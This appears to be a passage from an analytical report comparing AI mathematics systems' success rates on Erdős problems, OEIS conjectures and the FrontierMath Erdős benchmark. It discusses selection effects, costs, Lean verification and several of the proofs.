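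Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific contributor, proposed 37 percent of the conjectures, so they are less varied than their number suggests. For 47 percent, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside links or references. Adamczewski concludes that most had probably received little attention. Even a long reference list would not show that people had worked on a conjecture, since a paper can cite a sequence without trying to prove anything about it.

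### Aletheia's 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running the agent Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems that Bloom's catalogue then listed as open. Aletheia builds on Gemini Deep Think and writes ordinary mathematical prose, so it needs no Lean statement and can cite any published theorem, whether or not Mathlib contains it. But nothing guarantees that its proofs are correct.

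People could not read 700 proofs, so Aletheia first checked its own answers and passed on 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed these down to 27 for closer study by experts. Twelve of the 212 could not be graded clearly, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were mathematically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

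Eight of those 13 answers were already in the literature. In five cases, Aletheia found the published solution. In the other three, it worked out a proof, and people later found an earlier one. The other five answers seemed to be new, but three of them settled only part of a problem.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia considers its answer possibly correct | 212 | 30.3% |
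| The answer is mathematically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| It also addresses the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| It also seems to be new | 5 | 0.7% |
| It also settles the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

For one system on one list of problems, the success rate ranges from 0.3 to 30 percent, depending on how success is defined. A company could have counted every mathematically correct answer as a success and announced 9 percent, almost exactly the rate of the OEIS run.

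### Correct answers to the wrong question

Most of the 50 correct answers that did not address the intended problem came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's site explains which conventions it uses, but Aletheia had not received these explanations and often used another valid meaning, which could make a problem trivial. Clearer instructions might have prevented many of these misreadings. In other cases, the catalogue's statement of the problem or Erdős's original was missing a condition.

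Problem 75 shows how hard such errors can be to spot. Aletheia solved a nontrivial version, and Bloom's site had copied the question accurately from a paper by Erdős. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

After checking the proofs, Feng and colleagues searched the literature and considered what Erdős had intended, a stage they describe as the longest and most arduous. As they and outside experts looked further, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. One problem had been answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Another, problem 397, was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

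The team warns that a model may also reproduce a proof from its training data without identifying the source, which it calls "subconscious plagiarism." The team could tell from the logs that Aletheia had not simply looked up the three solutions it rediscovered, but not what the model had absorbed during training. Feng and colleagues think people may have already found even the five apparently new solutions and considered them too minor to publish. They also think none of the five would make a research paper by itself. Aletheia and human mathematicians later built on the best of them, for problem 1051, to reach a more general result.

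Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That is well supported for the 13 but has little bearing on the other 687, many of which may still be open because they are hard.

### What people had to check

Formal proof would have saved the Aletheia team part of its work, because Lean would have rejected the 137 wrong answers without anyone reading them. Lean would have accepted the other 63 if Aletheia had managed to formalize them, including 58 that missed the intended question or repeated a known answer. People read about 16 candidates for each answer to an intended question, and about 42 for each apparently new answer.

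Because reading written proofs takes effort, a prose-based run can also miss correct answers. Nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia rejected, and some may have been correct. The quick first round of human grading may have missed a few more. In the two Lean runs, the computer checked every finished proof, so no correct one could be missed this way. But an agent in those runs still failed if it had the right idea and could not formalize it, whereas Aletheia needed only a convincing written argument.

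None of the problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved two months later is among Aletheia's 13, although Aletheia wrote in prose. All of them except problem 26, whose original question Ruzsa had already answered, were still open in December and so should have been on Aletheia's list. That Aletheia missed them weakens the idea that Lean was the main obstacle, but the two systems used different models and budgets, and the result of a single attempt at each problem depends a lot on chance.

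### Why 2.5 percent became 8.9 percent

| Run | Attempted | How the list was made | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems in Lean | 353 statements | Every Erdős statement in the repository | A Lean proof of a statement that experts had checked | 2.5% |
| OEIS conjectures in Lean | 492 statements | Gemini's choice from 2,649 | A Lean proof of a correctly stated, previously unproved conjecture | 8.9% |
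| Erdős problems in prose | 700 problems | Every problem listed as open | A correct answer to the intended question, new or not | 1.9% |

The similar rates in the first and last rows measure different things. Aletheia's 1.9 percent includes eight answers that were already in print, and without them it falls to 0.7 percent. The Lean run might lose a success if such answers were excluded, since an earlier theorem implied the answer to problem 846. Its 2.5 percent also counts statements rather than problems, and two statements can belong to the same problem.

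The two Lean runs are easier to compare because both used the full-featured agent. The gap between their success rates is unlikely to be due to chance. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a gap this large would arise less than once in a thousand pairs of runs. Most of the gap must therefore come from the conjectures, how DeepMind chose them, or how much effort it spent on each. Tsoukalas and colleagues give the limit of 3,000 episodes only for the Erdős run.

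Gemini's filtering could have produced the whole gap between the OEIS and Erdős success rates. Gemini kept about 19 percent of the OEIS conjectures. If it had kept the same share of the Erdős statements, about 67 would have remained. If all nine solved statements were among them, the success rate would have been about 13 percent. If six were, it would have been about 9 percent, the same as the OEIS rate. If Gemini had been no better than chance at picking provable statements, the rate would have stayed near 2.5 percent on average.

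But the OEIS conjectures may also have been easier before any filtering. Their statements mostly involve integers and elementary operations, which suits Lean, and many had probably attracted little interest. DeepMind's team estimated to Adamczewski that a typical OEIS proof cost about $10 and the hardest few about $50, compared with a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. These figures suggest that the OEIS proofs were easier, but they don't show whether Gemini had picked out the easier conjectures or the whole collection was easier. A run on the 2,149 conjectures that Gemini rejected would have helped to separate these explanations, but DeepMind reported none.

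## The 68 hardest problems: FrontierMath Erdős and the proofs of October 2026

In August 2026, Thomas Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting of the 652 problems then open in his catalogue, whereas Gemini's filter had removed the famous conjectures from the OEIS run. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. His choices became FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 Lean conjectures that includes the sunflower conjecture and the $500 question in problem 138. Epoch AI released it on 1 September with results for five models. By the end of October, 17 of the 68 had been solved.

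### Two solved out of 68

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models could run Python and a computer algebra system and search an offline library of papers, but they had no internet access. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. Epoch AI reports that every failed attempt ended because the budget ran out.

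Astra had a larger budget than the rules allowed. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the software calculated Astra's costs at the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually cost between $545 and $572. Astra also disproved problem 1 in this run, but that attempt cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score. With a limit of $550, the score would have been three.

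Two out of 68 is 3 percent, close to AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5 percent, but DeepMind's list included every variant and side question in the repository. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before September.

GPT-5.6 Sol settled none of the 68 problems on Bloom's list, though with Meta's agent it had settled 8 of 236 open statements, most of them less prominent. This suggests that Bloom's list is harder, but the difference is too small to prove it. If both lists were equally hard for the model, it would still score zero out of 68 about one time in ten.

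### 172 attempts without a proof

Unlike DeepMind, Adamczewski and Bloom reported repeated runs on unsolved problems. They gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings, and it solved five of the 68 at least once.

| Problem | Question, in brief | Answer | Solved in | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If n positive integers have distinct subset sums, must the largest be at least a constant times 2^n? | No | 2 of 4 attempts | $405, $1,384 |
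| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours, however close it is to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n integers always involve far more than log n different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Does every rational exponent from 1 up to 2 describe how many edges a graph can have while avoiding some bipartite graph? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

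Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. Of the 63 conjectures it never solved, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, for a total of 172. A problem with a one-in-three chance of being solved per attempt, as 548 and 571 may have, would remain unsolved after three attempts about 30 percent of the time, so a few of the 56 could still be within reach. But 172 failures put the average chance per attempt below about 2 percent. At $300 an attempt, the next solution would cost at least $17,000 on average.

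The attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run had cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Larger budgets led to three more results, and four of the successes cost more than $300 or came from problems that Astra solved only once in three tries. Further spending seems to have produced no more solutions, at least for this model.

### Sets whose subset sums all differ

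Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. He dated it to 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of positive integers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 are the standard example, because every integer has only one binary expansion. The first four powers form the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also has 16 different subset sums, and its largest element is 7 instead of 8.

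Let N be the largest element of such a set with n members. The powers of 2 give N = 2^(n−1), and Erdős asked whether N must be at least some constant times 2^n. Tom Bohman had lowered the constant in the best known examples to 0.22002, which did not disprove the conjecture.

In the other direction, Erdős and Leo Moser proved in the 1950s that N is at least a constant times 2^n/√n. This is because the sum of a random subset has a standard deviation of at most √n·N/2, so at least three quarters of all subsets have sums within √n·N of the average. These sums are different integers in an interval of length 2√n·N, so 2√n·N must be at least about three quarters of 2^n. The conjecture was that the bound holds without the factor √n, so that N is at least a constant times 2^n.

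A counterexample needs many elements of similar size. If each element is at most half the next, as with the powers of 2, they add up to less than 2N, and 2^n different sums cannot fit below 2N unless N is at least about half of 2^n. One way to get many large elements is to start with several numbers of similar size and include their doubles. Starting with 10, 13 and 14 gives

{10, 13, 14, 20, 26, 28}.

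From 10 and 20 one can form 0, 10, 20 or 30, which is 10 times a number from 0 to 3. The other two pairs work the same way, so every subset sum has the form 10p + 13q + 14r with p, q and r between 0 and 3. Two of the 64 sums could coincide only if

10x + 13y + 14z = 0

had a solution with x, y and z between −3 and 3, not all zero.

The integer solutions of this equation form a lattice, an evenly spaced grid of points through the origin. Adding and subtracting copies of (−1, 4, −3) and (3, 2, −4) produces all of them. Every nonzero solution has an entry of size 4 or more, so no forbidden solution exists and all 64 sums are different. The largest element is 28, compared with 32 for the powers of 2.

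The starting numbers are the determinants obtained by writing the two vectors as the rows of a table and deleting one column. Deleting the first column gives 4·(−4) − (−3)·2 = −10, and deleting the second or third gives 13 and 14, up to sign. Small determinants therefore mean small elements, but they also mean that the lattice points lie close together. A lattice that is too dense has a point inside the forbidden cube, where every coordinate is less than 4 in absolute value.

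The same method works with d starting numbers, each doubled until it has k versions, so that n = dk. The forbidden cube then contains the points whose coordinates are all smaller than 2^k. If one measures the lattice in units of 2^k and all its determinants are at most D, the largest element of the set is at most about

(D/2) · 2^n.

One starting number gives the powers of 2, with D = 1. Three starting numbers can lower D to 3/4 when k is large, which makes the largest element about 0.375·2^n. Bohman's constant corresponds to D = 0.44. Refuting the conjecture this way requires lattices of increasing dimension for which D tends to zero.

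Adamczewski and Bloom describe Astra's proof in similar terms. It uses linear algebra to construct increasingly large square matrices of rational numbers whose determinants tend to zero. The matrices have extra properties that allow each one to be turned into a set with distinct subset sums. Bloom reinterpreted them as lattices while trying to understand the proof. Astra's construction may differ in detail from the small example. Constructing the matrices is the hard part, because a smaller determinant normally forces a lattice point into the cube.

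The proof shows that for every ε > 0, some such sets have N ≤ ε·2^n. In its current form, it gives no bound on how large n must be for a given ε, though Adamczewski and Bloom expect that a little more work would provide one. The bound of Erdős and Moser still stands, so 2^n/√n could still be the true order of growth. Astra's two successful attempts used essentially the same argument.

### Three colours, and a short proof from 1962's question

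Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough, which is true exactly when it has no odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Suppose that deleting at most f(n) lines is enough to make any n points of an infinite graph bipartite, where f(n) grows with n. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that the graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grew.

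Astra proved that it cannot. If f grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice, and a rate of about log n / log log n appears to be slow enough. The proof deletes lines in stages, first to destroy the short odd cycles and then the longer ones, until the graph is bipartite and two colours are enough. It then puts the lines back, one stage at a time. Each stage restores only a few lines, and the proof repairs the resulting clashes with a third colour, tightly controlling where that colour appears so that it can be used again at the next stage. By a standard compactness argument, three colours suffice for an infinite graph if they suffice for every finite part of it. Astra succeeded six times, using three different arguments.

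The proof for problem 548 is even shorter. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. Many special cases were known. The proof lists the n points in every possible order, and for each order it counts the points joined to the first one. If the graph has m lines, the total over all orders is 2m·(n − 1)!. An induction, the only difficult step, shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the graph, the total is at most (k − 2)·n!. Dividing by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so the graph has too few lines to satisfy the condition.

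For problem 126, Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the sums of pairs from n integers together have at least a constant times log n different prime factors. Astra used elementary methods to raise this bound to a constant times √n, and found three proofs of differing strength. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

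At least three of these famous problems therefore had short, elementary answers that specialists had missed, much like the obscure problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved. Bloom had mostly chosen problems that had received a great deal of attention, but he warned that some might still have simple solutions. The five are a biased sample of the 68, because the benchmark accepts only proofs that the model can also write in Lean. A solution that, like the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, relied on a deep theorem missing from Mathlib would probably have exhausted the budget.

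### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI published papers by an unreleased model on open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI regards 63 percent of these problems as fully solved and reports results on special cases of another 27 percent. The results include the first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where they could lie, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spaced.

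Unlike most announcements of this kind, the release included the number of problems given to the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that there were about 4,000. Leech and colleagues divide 372 by 4,000 to get a rate of 9 percent. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, the rate is just under 6 percent. Both rates depend on how OpenAI chose the problems.

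OpenAI disclosed far less about individual attempts. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and according to Leech and colleagues the prompts are available only for the same ten. Outsiders therefore know how many attempts failed but little about how they failed. DeepMind's single paragraph on its 344 failures offers roughly the same level of detail. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly into $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The proof about the zeta function, however, did not come from the standard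 procedure.

OpenAI had also published ten results in August, including several on Erdős problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That is a very low average of about $200 per result, but it covers only the solutions, and the paper doesn't state how many problems OpenAI tried.

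### Checking and reception

Lean had checked fewer than half of the October papers when they appeared. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, gives the figure as 300 results out of 719 manuscripts. OpenAI had by then removed three papers because of a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs on this scale are normal in frontier mathematics, and that as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. DeepMind's experts had to make the same check for each of the nine. The check is easy for some results, such as the one about the zeta function, whose Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition.

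A proof that passes Lean can still be hard to learn from. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib and found that 40 percent of the AI-written proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 percent of the proofs in Mathlib. An intermediate claim normally saves work or shows the structure of an argument, but many of those in the AI-written proofs did neither.

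Mathematicians were impressed and worried, often both at once. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) describes a field split between excitement about faster discovery and alarm about peer review, research culture and the value of graduate study. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short comments in the first days. Tim Santens wrote there that he had thought of the result on the zeta function as science fiction. Roman Sauer recognised his own technique of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory in the solutions to two quite unrelated problems, and called the solutions deeply creative.

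Sauer's comment is relevant to whether such proofs contain new ideas, since the technique was already known, though not its use on those two problems. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the zeta function likewise describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. More generally, Adamczewski and Bloom say that even famous problems can be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a clever repackaging of old ones.

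### What became of the 344

OpenAI's announcement gives no number for Erdős problems, and there seems to be no published tally that tracks each of DeepMind's 344 unsolved statements. Two partial counts give an idea of the scale.

The first is the list of solved problems on Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, which counts solutions found with or without AI. On 29 October 2026 it included 17 of the 68 problems. Astra had solved five of these by 1 September, and the other twelve followed within two months, many in OpenAI's October release. The Lean statements for about three quarters of the 68 conjectures come from Formal Conjectures. If the same proportion holds for the solved problems, about a dozen of them came from that repository. Most of those were probably in DeepMind's run, although the repository had grown since February.

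The second count comes from the random sample of 100 statements, from Erdős and other sources, on which AlphaProof Nexus had scored zero. By November, 17 of them counted as solved. The same share of the 344 Erdős problems the agent failed to solve would be about 58, though with a sample this small the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 88. So perhaps one in six of the agent's failures had been settled nine months after the run.

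The problems that Bloom considered hardest were solved at least as often as a random selection, 25 percent against 17. The gap could easily be chance, but if difficulty alone decided which problems AI solves, one would expect the hardest to be solved less often. A likely explanation is that they received more attention. OpenAI gave its model major open problems, and a $300 attempt at each of Bloom's 68 is more effort than most obscure variants ever receive. Solutions to obscure questions may also take longer to appear in the records.

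Smaller projects have contributed too. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how an amateur, Price, used a single GPT-5.4 Pro prompt to solve an Erdős problem that had eluded prominent mathematicians. The model's method seems to have been entirely new for problems of this kind. Star Fleet Math, a system that Colin Snyder built around GPT-5.6, lists 27 proposed Lean solutions to Erdős problems. One is for problem 123, which carries a $250 prize and asks whether every large integer is a sum of distinct numbers of the form a^k·b^l·c^m, none of which divides another. Bloom's wording allows a, b or c to be 1, but Snyder's Lean statement excludes this case. Someone therefore has to judge whether the amended version is the one Erdős meant, as DeepMind's team did for problem 741.

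Some of the later solutions to problems on DeepMind's list are thus short arguments and others may contain new ideas, but nobody has sorted them. It is too early to say whether the solutions to the 12 problems on Bloom's list solved in September and October contain new ideas.

### Early models or hard problems

The 2.5 percent solve rate may reflect the limits of early 2026 models. The benchmark supports this fairly directly. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same 68 conjectures with the same tools and nominally the same budget, and only Astra, the newer model, solved any. Repeated attempts with Astra left 63 conjectures unsolved, but twelve of those were solved in the following two months. A better model seems to have solved conjectures that repeated attempts with Astra could not, though this comparison is less clean because OpenAI's internal model did not have to follow Epoch AI's protocol.

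On the other reading, AI still solves hard problems only rarely and at great cost. Epoch AI wrote on 1 September that AI breakthroughs of this kind were "real but still fairly uncommon". Three quarters of Bloom's list was still open at the end of October, and OpenAI's model had failed to solve the large majority of its 4,000 problems. Even the lowest estimates here come to thousands of dollars per solution when failures are included.

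The second reading is right about any single run but a poor guide to the next one. Astra's 3 percent and OpenAI's 6 percent resemble the 2.5 percent of February only because people keep choosing harder problems. DeepMind's agent reached its rate with the help of side questions and variants, while Astra reached a similar rate on a list from which Bloom had deliberately excluded such questions. A success rate that stays in single digits while the problems get harder is a sign of rapid progress, and it will probably stay there as long as researchers choose problems that earlier systems could not solve.

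None of these rates measures the work of formulating a problem. Terence Tao predicts in Axios' *AI is changing math* that proofs will go from scarce to abundant, which would make choosing questions more important. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says of his own work that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Litt sees research first as a search for the simplest situation that mathematicians do not understand, and only second as solving problems.

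His remark also applies to the failed sketches from DeepMind's run. The agent was given its 353 questions, but to answer one it had to find intermediate statements that were easier than the target and still implied it. In many of the failures it found none and restated the target as a lemma.
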